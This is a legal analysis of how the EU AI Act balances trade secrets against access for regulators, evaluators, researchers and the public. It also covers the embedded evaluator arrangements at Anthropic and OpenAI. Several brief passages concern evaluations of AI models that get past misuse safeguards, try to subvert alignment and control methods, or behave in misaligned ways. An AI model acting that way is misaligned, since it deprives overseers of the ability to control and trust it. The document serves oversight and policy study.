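Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider has a right to see the evidence to defend itself, but that evidence may contain other companies' secrets. Articles 8 and 9 of the Implementing Regulation set binding rules for how the Commission must balance the provider's right against the protection of those secrets.

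Suppose the Commission accuses company B of inadequate testing, and B replies that nobody could have tested such a model thoroughly in the time available. The Commission might use A's report to show that someone did, so A has to worry about the case even though it is not accused of anything.

Once the Commission has sent B its preliminary findings, B can ask for access to the file. B then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. In A's report, B could probably read about the tests but not the architecture.

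The Commission must normally also give the full, unredacted file to a limited number of lawyers, economic advisers or technical experts whom B hires. None of them may be B's employees, and B must give the Commission their names in advance. They must not show B the documents or tell it what they contain, and they may use the documents only in this case or in related proceedings under the Act. The Commission can send the documents electronically or require the advisers and experts to read some or all of them at its offices.

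This arrangement lets B's technical expert check whether the architecture made A's model easier to test. If it did, the comparison with B would be unfair, and B's lawyers could argue this without telling B how A's model works. But they might struggle to explain their strategy to B because B cannot see the evidence behind it.

B's outside team has one week after it gets access to request a non-confidential version of a document that B has not received, or to ask the Commission to admit more outside advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when B cannot properly defend itself otherwise. It must first seek the consent of whoever submitted the document, but if they refuse, it can set the terms itself.

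In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside team, or redact it, if the likely harm to the party that submitted it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. The three pages might qualify for this if they had no bearing on the tests. B also has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. To avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work, the Commission can give access to redacted documents instead of the full file.

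To keep the three pages from B, A may have to justify each redaction. The Commission can set a deadline by which A must:

1. identify the confidential passages and the people or companies from whom they should be kept;
2. explain, for each document or part of a document, why the information is confidential;
3. supply a version with those passages clearly redacted;
4. describe briefly what each redaction covers, without revealing the secret.

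A might describe the three pages as "design feature that reduces running costs" and explain that a rival could copy the feature within months. A general statement that the whole report is commercially sensitive would not be enough. If A does not do what the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can also reject A's claim, either because the information is not secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must then tell A what it intends to disclose and give A one week to object. If A objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least one week after it notifies A of the decision. That week gives A time to ask the EU courts for an urgent order, which A needs because bringing a case does not by itself stop the disclosure.

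An evaluator that voluntarily sends a report to the Commission agrees, under Article 9(2), that the Commission may give access to it under Article 8. The redaction rules still apply, but the evaluator cannot later insist that nobody on the other side sees the report. If the report contains A's secrets, sending it may also breach the evaluator's contract with A.

For AI systems such as chatbots, the Digital Omnibus introduced a similar procedure in Article 75d of the Act. The company under investigation sees the AI Office's file under negotiated terms that take account of business secrets, and the Office sets them if the parties disagree.

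### What can a provider do after a leak?

A provider's remedies depend on who leaked the information, because Article 78 does not provide any itself.

If the Commission leaks a provider's information, the provider can claim damages from the Union in the EU courts under Article 340 of the Treaty. It must prove that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the provider, and that the breach caused actual damage. Such a claim succeeded in *Adams v Commission* (1985). An executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had secretly given the Commission documents about the company's conduct. The Commission passed on copies that helped the company to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable for only half of his losses because he had also been careless.

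A case over a leaked model architecture would be harder. The provider would have to show that the details came from the Commission and not from its own staff, the evaluator or a former employee. It would also have to put a value on the lost advantage, even though a rival might have found the same idea independently a few months later.

If an appointed expert was responsible for a leak, the Commission could end the appointment, but that would not compensate the provider. The provider could sue the expert under national trade secrets law, or argue that the Union is liable because the expert was acting on its behalf. The provider would probably have no contract with the expert to enforce.

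A provider has a clearer claim against an evaluator it hired. The provider can sue for breach of contract and can often rely on trade secrets law too. The Trade Secrets Directive requires EU countries to let courts prohibit the use or disclosure of a stolen secret, order the destruction of documents and award damages. Courts can also act against a rival that knew, or should have known, that it had received the secret unlawfully. A contract can also set a fixed penalty or require the evaluator to carry insurance.

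An evaluator with an annual income of €5 million could not compensate a provider for the loss of a secret worth €500 million, whereas the Union could. An order to stop using a secret also does little good once the secret is public. The provider's best protection is to limit what it hands over, for example by keeping the weights on its own servers.

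## Can a provider refuse access to protect trade secrets?

A provider probably cannot refuse the Commission access to a model just because it would reveal trade secrets. The provider can dispute whether the Commission needs the access and take the dispute to the EU courts. It has much more freedom to refuse private evaluators and researchers, because no law entitles them to see its secrets.

### What counts as a trade secret

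Trade secrets had markedly uneven protection across the member states until 2016, according to Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) then introduced a common definition, which member states had to write into national law. Under Article 2(1), information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
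- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A combination of public facts can qualify as a trade secret if the exact combination is not generally known. Under recital 14 of the Trade Secrets Directive, the commercial value can be potential, but trivial information does not count.

| Material | Usually a trade secret? | What could change the answer |
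|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if they stay on protected servers | The company publishes them |
| Source code | Yes, for the company's own training and safety software | Parts of it are open source |
| Training data | Often, because the selection and proportions can be secret even if every page is public | The company discloses its sources and methods |
| System prompt | Sometimes | The company publishes it, or users can easily get the model to repeat it |
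| Evaluation results | It depends on what they reveal | The company reports them publicly |

Evaluation results are the hardest case. If a test shows that a model can help people make a pathogen, the company might call the result a trade secret because publishing it would drive away customers. Recital 14 of the Trade Secrets Directive partly supports this claim, since information can have commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business. But under the recital, the holder should also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and wanting to hide a danger from the regulator is hardly legitimate. The company has a better case for protecting results that reveal how the model works.

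Evaluators can have trade secrets too. A set of unpublished test questions may be valuable because no developer has been able to train a model on it.

A trade secret stays protected when a company shares it with an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. If the company shares it without such an agreement, a court might find that the company did not take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies therefore have a good legal reason to require a confidentiality agreement before they give evaluators deep access.

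### The case against refusing the Commission

Article 92(5) of the Act requires the provider to supply what the Commission requests, with no exception for trade secrets. Article 92(3) expressly allows the Commission to request access to source code, which software companies commonly keep secret. If secrecy were enough to justify refusal, the Commission could rarely use that power.

Article 78 of the AI Act, which a provider might cite to refuse access, does not give companies a right to withhold trade secrets. It protects trade secrets by name, but it governs how authorities treat information they have "obtained in carrying out their tasks", which will sometimes include trade secrets.

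The Act limits disclosure where lawmakers wanted a limit. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to give information to businesses that build on their models, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) cites it as a provision under which trade secrets can restrict what those businesses receive. Article 92 contains no similar restriction on what the Commission receives.

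The Trade Secrets Directive does not help the provider either. Under Article 1(2)(b), it does not affect EU or national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest. Article 3(2) adds that acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. That wording is broad enough to cover experts the Commission appoints. Recital 18 gives statutory audits as an example and states that whoever receives the secret may still have a duty to keep it confidential.

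The same reasoning applies to other companies' secrets. A provider may have promised a training data supplier to keep the data confidential. Breaking that promise would normally be unlawful under Article 4(3) of the Directive, but Article 3(2) makes disclosure lawful when the law requires it. The provider should probably warn the supplier and mark the material as confidential, but could not refuse access because of the contract.

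However, because of the words "to the extent" in Article 3(2), if the Commission demanded more than Article 92 allows, the Directive would not make the excess lawful.

### What a provider can still argue

The provider's best arguments are about the scope of a request. It can argue that the Commission does not need a particular secret, or could get the same evidence in a less intrusive way.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, any "additional information" the Commission requests must be necessary, though this condition does not apply to documentation that the Act already requires. A provider would therefore have trouble arguing that the Commission does not need its risk assessment, but could contest a demand for years of internal emails.

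Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires access to a model to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and refers to the elements of the model "which are necessary" to achieve the objectives in Article 92 of the AI Act. Recital 1 gives proportionality as one reason why the Commission must specify the technical means and conditions of access. In EU law, a proportionate measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

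For example, the Commission might want to know whether ordinary users can get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse, and ask for API access, the source code of the safety filters and the weights. The provider could not realistically object to API access. It could argue that ordinary users never see the filters' code, but the Commission could answer that reading the code would help it find weaknesses that random testing would miss. The demand for weights would be the hardest to justify, because ordinary users do not have them.

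If the Commission also wants to know what a criminal could do with stolen weights, its evaluators would have a good reason to retrain the model, and the provider could hardly object to all access to the weights. The provider could still ask the evaluators to work on its servers.

Companies can strengthen this kind of argument by offering a workable alternative. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied evaluation code and a set of biology questions. OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, placed the model and the questions in a secure enclave, which certified that it ran only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation itself took less than two hours. But Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the Commission might not want a company under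 investigation to do that.

A provider can also rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property (Article 17). Under Article 52, the EU can limit these rights by law if the limit is proportionate and respects their essence. The Charter therefore mostly strengthens the argument that a demand for access is disproportionate. It would help a provider that had to send a copy of its weights to a poorly secured laboratory more than one that had to let two officials examine them on its premises.

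### Taking the dispute to court

The provider can ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision requesting access. It normally has two months to do so under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Bringing the case does not suspend the decision, so the provider must comply in the meantime unless it obtains an interim order.

Competition law gives some idea of which objections might succeed. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission's reasons were too vague and generic. A provider could raise the same objection if the Commission cited "systemic risk" in an access decision without saying which risk it suspected or why.

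In 2020, Facebook challenged a demand for documents in a competition investigation. The president of the General Court suspended the demand only for sensitive personal documents, and only until officials could examine them in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present. The case concerned personal data, not trade secrets, but a court could take a similar approach to a model's weights by restricting how officials examine them without denying access.

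An interim order may be hard to get. The provider would have to show that, without the order, it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Recital 26 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive states that public disclosure of a trade secret cannot be undone. But the Commission would reply that showing the secret to officials bound by confidentiality does not make it public. The provider would need evidence of a specific danger, such as an expert with weak security or a plan to copy the weights to an unsuitable system.

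If the Commission fines the provider for refusing, the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" to review the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The court can replace the Commission's assessment with its own and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that simply refuses is therefore relying on the court to agree with it. It would usually be safer to give access to the undisputed parts of the model on time, propose a secure alternative for the rest, and challenge the decision if the Commission rejects the proposal.

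### Private evaluators depend on an agreement

An evaluator that a signatory hires before release has no legal right to the company's secrets and cannot order the company to give it access to the model. Signatories to the Code commit to providing "adequate" access, but the company and the evaluator negotiate what counts as adequate and the terms of the confidentiality agreement. If they cannot agree, the evaluator can decline the work or publish its objections, as far as any agreement it has already signed permits.

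The Code is voluntary, so it is not a law requiring disclosure under Article 3(2) of the Directive, and an evaluator has to rely on the company's consent. Under Article 4(3), the evaluator acts unlawfully if it breaches a confidentiality agreement or a contractual limit on how it may use a secret. For example, permission to use gradients to look for jailbreaks does not necessarily include permission to use them to work out the model's architecture.

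The company's freedom is limited because it must account to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, the company must describe in its Model Report the access and resources it gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators, or arrange for the outside evaluators to send this information directly to the Office. If the internal team spent two months examining the model's activations and the outside evaluators got a week with an API, the Office could ask why a week of API access was adequate. The company could cite trade secrets, but would still have to show that the evaluation was good enough.

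The Code is more specific about access for researchers after release. Under Measure 3.5, companies commit to giving them the model's chain of thought "if available", with no general exception for trade secrets. "If available" is better read as requiring only that the chain of thought exists, because the same measure elsewhere expressly mentions "hidden chains-of-thought" as something companies should monitor. A company might still argue that a chain of thought it hides from customers is not available. If there is a real risk of copying, the company could choose fewer researchers or make them work on its premises.

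Recital (d) of the Code gives companies a little more support, because it preserves confidentiality duties "to the extent required by Union law". EU law does not normally require a company to keep its own secrets, so the recital is more useful when the material belongs to someone else, such as a business customer whose data appears in the company's logs.

Companies that have not signed the Code have made none of these promises and can refuse private evaluators and researchers altogether. Article 3(1)(b) of the Directive still allows anyone to learn a trade secret by observing or testing a publicly available product, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Terms of use that ban reverse engineering may create such a duty, although other laws can limit those terms.

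Some people can also lawfully reveal secrets that they already know. Under Article 5, courts must dismiss a trade-secrets claim if the person disclosed the secret:

- to exercise freedom of expression and information, including media freedom;
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, with the aim of protecting the general public interest;
- to workers' representatives who needed it for their legitimate functions;
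- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

These exceptions are defences for someone facing a claim. An evaluator that proved a company had falsified its safety results might be able to publish the proof, but could not use Article 5 to demand the company's training code.

### Why must the Model Report be unredacted?

Under Measure 7.7 of the Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws require them. It cannot redact the report to protect trade secrets. The Office uses the report to check whether the company has properly assessed and reduced systemic risks, and a company that could redact trade secrets could also remove evidence that it had not. The rule binds only signatories.

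Some of the information required in the report would be especially valuable to competitors. Under Measure 7.5, the report must include relevant information about material changes in the systemic risk landscape. Examples are new architectures that make models much more efficient, scaling laws that point to new ways to improve them, and techniques that make it easier to train a model across many sites. The report must also describe, at a high level, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

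Different rules apply to the other documents that signatories produce:

| Document | Who receives it | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing risk | AI Office | Nothing; the Code requires "unredacted" access |
| Model Report | AI Office | What national security laws require it to remove |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | What other EU law requires it to remove |
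| Published summaries | The public | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

A company may leave a commercially sensitive new architecture out of its published summary, but must still describe it to the AI Office if the architecture materially changes the risks.

### The national security exception and American companies

The exception covers national security laws "to which Signatories are subject", without requiring them to be European. An American company can therefore rely on American law, just as a French company could rely on French defence secrecy rules.

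Classified information is the clearest example. Some knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret under the US Atomic Energy Act, no matter who produced it. If an American company tested its model on such material with a government laboratory, it might have to remove the questions, the answers and perhaps the scores from its report. The AI Office would then see the company's conclusion that the nuclear risk was acceptable, but not the evidence for it. The company could provide some evidence through a proxy evaluation, which tests similar skills on material that is not secret. The Code lists this as a possible method.

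US export controls could matter more, because they can restrict the transfer of even unclassified technology to foreigners. A company might argue that these controls prevent it from giving European officials details of a model with strong cyber abilities. The exception would apply only if the rule prohibits the disclosure and counts as a national security law. An informal request from the US government would probably not be enough, because the Code refers to redactions required by law. If the company could get an export licence, the Office could reasonably expect it to apply for one.

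The Code does not expressly require a company to identify the law behind each redaction. The Office would be wise to ask, since it cannot otherwise tell whether a law prohibits disclosure or the company is withholding information out of commercial caution. The exception applies only to the Model Report. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act contain no equivalent, so an American company could rely on the exception when filing its report and still face a binding demand for the same information.

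### How two other EU laws handle the same conflict

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives some researchers a right to data that the AI Act does not. These "vetted researchers", who have passed an official check, can use the data to study systemic risks on very large platforms and search engines. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, requests the data from the platform on their behalf.

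The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, according to *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provision. Article 40(5) allows this if the platform does not have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. But the platform must also propose at least one other way to provide access, and the regulator decides.

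*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, explains in recital 21 that commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, for example by adding security requirements, but not to refuse access automatically. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment from which they cannot take the data. The platform can ask for mediation, but the regulator does not have to take part or accept the outcome.

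If the AI Act had a similar rule, a company that did not want to give a university its model's chains of thought would have to offer an alternative, such as letting the researchers read them at its offices. An outside authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough, whereas under the Code the company makes the initial decision itself. Even under the DSA, researchers still faced serious legal and technical barriers to access in 2025.

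The other comparison comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit company's automated assessment had rated her credit insufficient. She wanted to know how the assessment worked. The credit company said it had to protect a trade secret, and the information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

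On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation she could understand. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that assessed her must explain which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the company believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

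Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes from the ruling that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as automatic grounds for refusing access need revision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that the judgment doesn't specify when and how companies should consult the authority, and that it gives authorities more work.

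The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not decide what happens under Article 92 of the AI Act, but it weakens any claim that EU law lets companies keep trade secrets from regulators as a matter of principle. In the credit case, the authority or court decides a dispute between two other parties, whereas under Article 92 the Commission requests information for its own investigation and also decides whether its request is proportionate. Providers therefore have a greater need for review by an independent court.

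| Who wants access | Can a trade secret block it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, under the AI Act | Probably not by itself | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| A private evaluator or researcher, under the Code | Often, in practice | The company, which answers to the AI Office |
| A vetted researcher, under the DSA | Not automatically, but it can change the means of access | The Digital Services Coordinator |
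| A person seeking an explanation, under the GDPR | Perhaps for part of the information | The supervisory authority or a court |

### Source code in trade agreements

Several EU trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of software owned by the other party's companies. The clauses are meant to stop countries from making foreign businesses hand over their technology in return for market access. They contain exceptions, so in most cases they give a developer only a weak argument that the Commission cannot request code under Article 92.

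The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, has the clearest exception. It lets regulators obtain source code to investigate whether a company complies with the law, as long as they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. An Article 92 evaluation fits this exception well.

The exception in Article 207 of the agreement with the United Kingdom is narrower, covering regulators that enforce laws on the public safety of users online. A test of whether a chatbot manipulates its users might qualify, but it is less obvious that a test for biological weapons would, since most potential victims are not users. The EU could instead rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which allow measures necessary for purposes such as maintaining public security and protecting human life.

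Article 8.73 of the agreement with Japan has specific exceptions for courts and competition authorities but none for regulators in general, so the EU would have to rely on the general and security exceptions there too. Either way, it would need to explain why it needed the code, and the provider could raise its argument about necessity again in another form.

The source code clauses in EU trade agreements would give most leading developers little help. The EU has no comprehensive trade agreement with the United States or China, where most of these developers are based. A British subsidiary of an American company might benefit, but only for software that it owns. Companies also cannot enforce the agreements with Britain and Japan directly in the EU courts, so a developer would have to persuade its government to raise the dispute. The clauses also don't cover weights, so a developer that relied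 on one might keep its training software from the Commission and still have to give access to the weights.

### Too much secrecy or too little?

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* argues that the Act leaves too much hidden from businesses that build on general-purpose models. A company that uses another company's model in a recruitment tool must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. However, it receives only the information listed in Annex XII, which is part of the Annex XI technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can obtain. The paper accepts that limits based on trade secrets may be proportionate, but says that they can reduce this information further and that the Code does not solve this problem.

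Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the two companies, but a small recruitment firm may have little power to negotiate one with a large AI developer. Private evaluators have a similar problem because they also depend on terms that the developer accepts. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive. For example, a company can say that it removed dangerous material from the training data without letting anyone check.

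The argument that the Act protects secrets too little has come mainly from industry. In their responses to the draft Implementing Regulation, the technology associations BSA and CCIA Europe asked for narrower access to models. Their strongest point is that every additional person or computer with access to a valuable secret creates another chance of a leak, which no later court judgment can reverse. That is a good reason to control how evaluators see the weights, but not to let a company decide which evidence its regulator may examine, particularly when the regulator suspects that the company's own tests missed something.

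The two complaints mostly concern different parties. The Commission can get access to nearly everything it can show it needs, while business customers and private evaluators often get only what a developer is willing to share. Stronger confidentiality could help both sides if it made developers willing to share more. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside tests of proprietary systems need to keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests private.

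## What may be disclosed about an evaluation?

The AI Act gives the public no right to read an evaluation of a general-purpose model. Disclosure depends mostly on the provider and its agreement with the evaluator. People can also ask the Commission for documents it holds, and EU law protects some employees and contractors who report wrongdoing.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.4 of the Code, a signatory's Model Report must include reports from its outside evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Including a report does not imply that the signatory endorses it, so a signatory can attach a critical report and explain why it disagrees. Samwald and colleagues added that evaluators must be able to keep control over publishing their findings.

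The condition about control mainly restricts the company. A signatory may send its Model Report to the AI Office through a public link, and the condition should stop it from publishing an evaluator's unfinished findings that way. But Measure 7.4 does not override a confidentiality agreement that the evaluator has signed, so the evaluator's right to publish has to come from that agreement.

Under Measure 7.3, a company may let evaluators describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office instead of reporting these itself. The evaluators' own account could matter if the test was short. For example, if the company wrote that they had the model for ten days, the evaluators could add that the API was down for four of those days. This direct route does not cover their findings.

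The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Officials can use these samples to interpret the results themselves. If outside evaluators ran the tests, the company may first need their permission, because it has promised not to undermine their work by storing the inputs and outputs.

### What the public receives

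Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing a summary of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe, at a high level, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. Signatories remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The measure sets no deadline and does not require the summary to name the outside evaluators or report what they found.

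Outside researchers can find mistakes in a risk assessment only if they can read it, so publication is part of assessing the risk. This is the best reply to a company, which could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar argument about loss of control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so a private auditor's verdict would rest on judgement that nobody else could check.

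Companies say that some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's alternative is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions with as much of it as possible.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The arrangement follows from promises Anthropic made in September and from a White House accord on outside evaluation, not from the Code.

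Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

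Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, under much broader redaction terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The broader terms may mean that METR did this work under a separate agreement.

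The redactions did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The subject of an evaluation seems to affect how much a company redacts. In its early 2026 pilot study of misaligned behaviour in AI agents inside four companies, METR reported that, with exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evidence about what speeds up a company's research is much more useful to its competitors than evidence about misaligned behaviour.

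On 27 November, the UK House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day that the committee would treat the material confidentially, so Anthropic's reason for not publishing it did not justify withholding it from the committee. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

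Byrne's distinction is sound, and the Code already makes it. Signatories may remove commercial secrets from what they publish but not from the Model Report. METR's assessment might fall outside Measure 7.4, because it examined the company's research and not a particular model before release. If the AI Office needed the assessment to check compliance, it could instead demand it under Article 91 of the Act.

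### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ by evaluator.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will publish two reports. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

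Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. Transluce will publicly report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

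| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
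| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR will start its work at OpenAI by examining misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

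Critics said the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

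### How these terms compare with the Code

In some respects, these evaluators have better terms than those in the Code. They can study training, monitoring and internal use, which Appendix 3.4 does not expressly cover. They can also comment on redactions, a right the Code does not give them. This is perhaps the most useful addition, because without such comments readers could not tell whether a report had lost a few customer names or most of its evidence. Publishing the terms is also an improvement, since Brundage and colleagues found that the public can rarely see such contracts.

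OpenAI's terms are harder to reconcile with the Code's idea that evaluators control the publication of their findings. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information could cover nearly all the evidence in it. The ban on publishing results about internal models could also hide a serious problem in a model that OpenAI never releases. A company that can delay publication may delay it until after a launch. The Code limits delays to 30 business days in most cases, but only for researchers who get access after release.

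Brundage and colleagues recommend that the public get a redacted report and that the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. Transluce's agreement secures the redacted report for the public and the full report for the board. The AI Office may also receive the full findings, depending on whether the work counts as an outside evaluation under the Code and on what the confidentiality terms allow.

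### Asking the Commission for documents

Regulation 1049/2001, which is binding law, lets EU citizens and anyone who lives or has a registered office in the EU request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. They can therefore, in principle, request a Model Report. Applicants need not give a reason, and journalists have the same rights as everyone else. For applicants outside these groups, such as an American reporter living in New York, access is at the Commission's discretion.

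The exceptions in Article 4 would cover much of a Model Report. The Commission must refuse access to anything whose disclosure would undermine public security, such as a working method for getting dangerous biological advice from a model. It must also protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A general appeal to the importance of AI safety would probably not establish such an interest. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

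The EU courts let the Commission presume that every document in some kinds of file is confidential. The Court of Justice accepted this presumption for cartel files in *Commission v EnBW* (2014). The Commission would have a good case for the same presumption once it had opened proceedings against an AI company, because the Implementing Regulation limits who can read the file in those proceedings.

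A Model Report outside any proceedings is more like the dossier a drug company sends to its regulator. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report with limited redactions. The agency did not have to presume that the report was confidential, and the company had not shown specifically how its release would cause harm. An AI company would argue that Article 78 of the AI Act puts more weight on secrecy, but no court appears to have decided the point.

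The formal deadlines are fairly short. If the Commission registered a request on Monday 11 January 2027, it would have to answer within 15 working days, by Monday 1 February. If the applicant asked for a review that same day, the second answer would be due by 22 February, or by 15 March if the Commission extended the deadline (ignoring public holidays). After a second refusal, the applicant could go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Commission normally consults the company unless the answer is clear, but the company cannot veto disclosure and would have to go to court to prevent it.

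Neither a request for a Model Report under the regulation nor a decision on one appears to have become public by early December 2026. A narrow request might be more likely to succeed than a request for a whole report. For example, an applicant could ask for a list of the Model Reports the Office has received, showing the date of each and whether the company used an outside evaluator.

### Staff who report wrongdoing

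Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive, Directive 2019/1937, to people who report infringements of the Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive takes effect through national laws, which bind employers. It covers employees, former employees, volunteers and people who work for contractors, so it can cover an evaluator's staff.

To be protected under the EU Whistleblower Directive, whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and concerns a breach. They can report it inside the company or go directly to an authority. The AI Office runs a Whistleblower Tool for people who work with model providers, and the European Commission says it will treat reports confidentially. The directive protects public disclosure in fewer cases, mainly when an earlier report to an authority led to no appropriate action in time,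 or when the public faces an imminent danger.

If an engineer in a company's Paris office learned that the company had ignored a failed biological test when assessing a model's risks, the engineer could send the AI Office the test results even if they were trade secrets. This is because the Whistleblower Directive treats a disclosure that meets its conditions as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. A confidentiality agreement could not remove this protection. If the company then dismissed the engineer, a court would presume retaliation unless the company proved that it had other good reasons.

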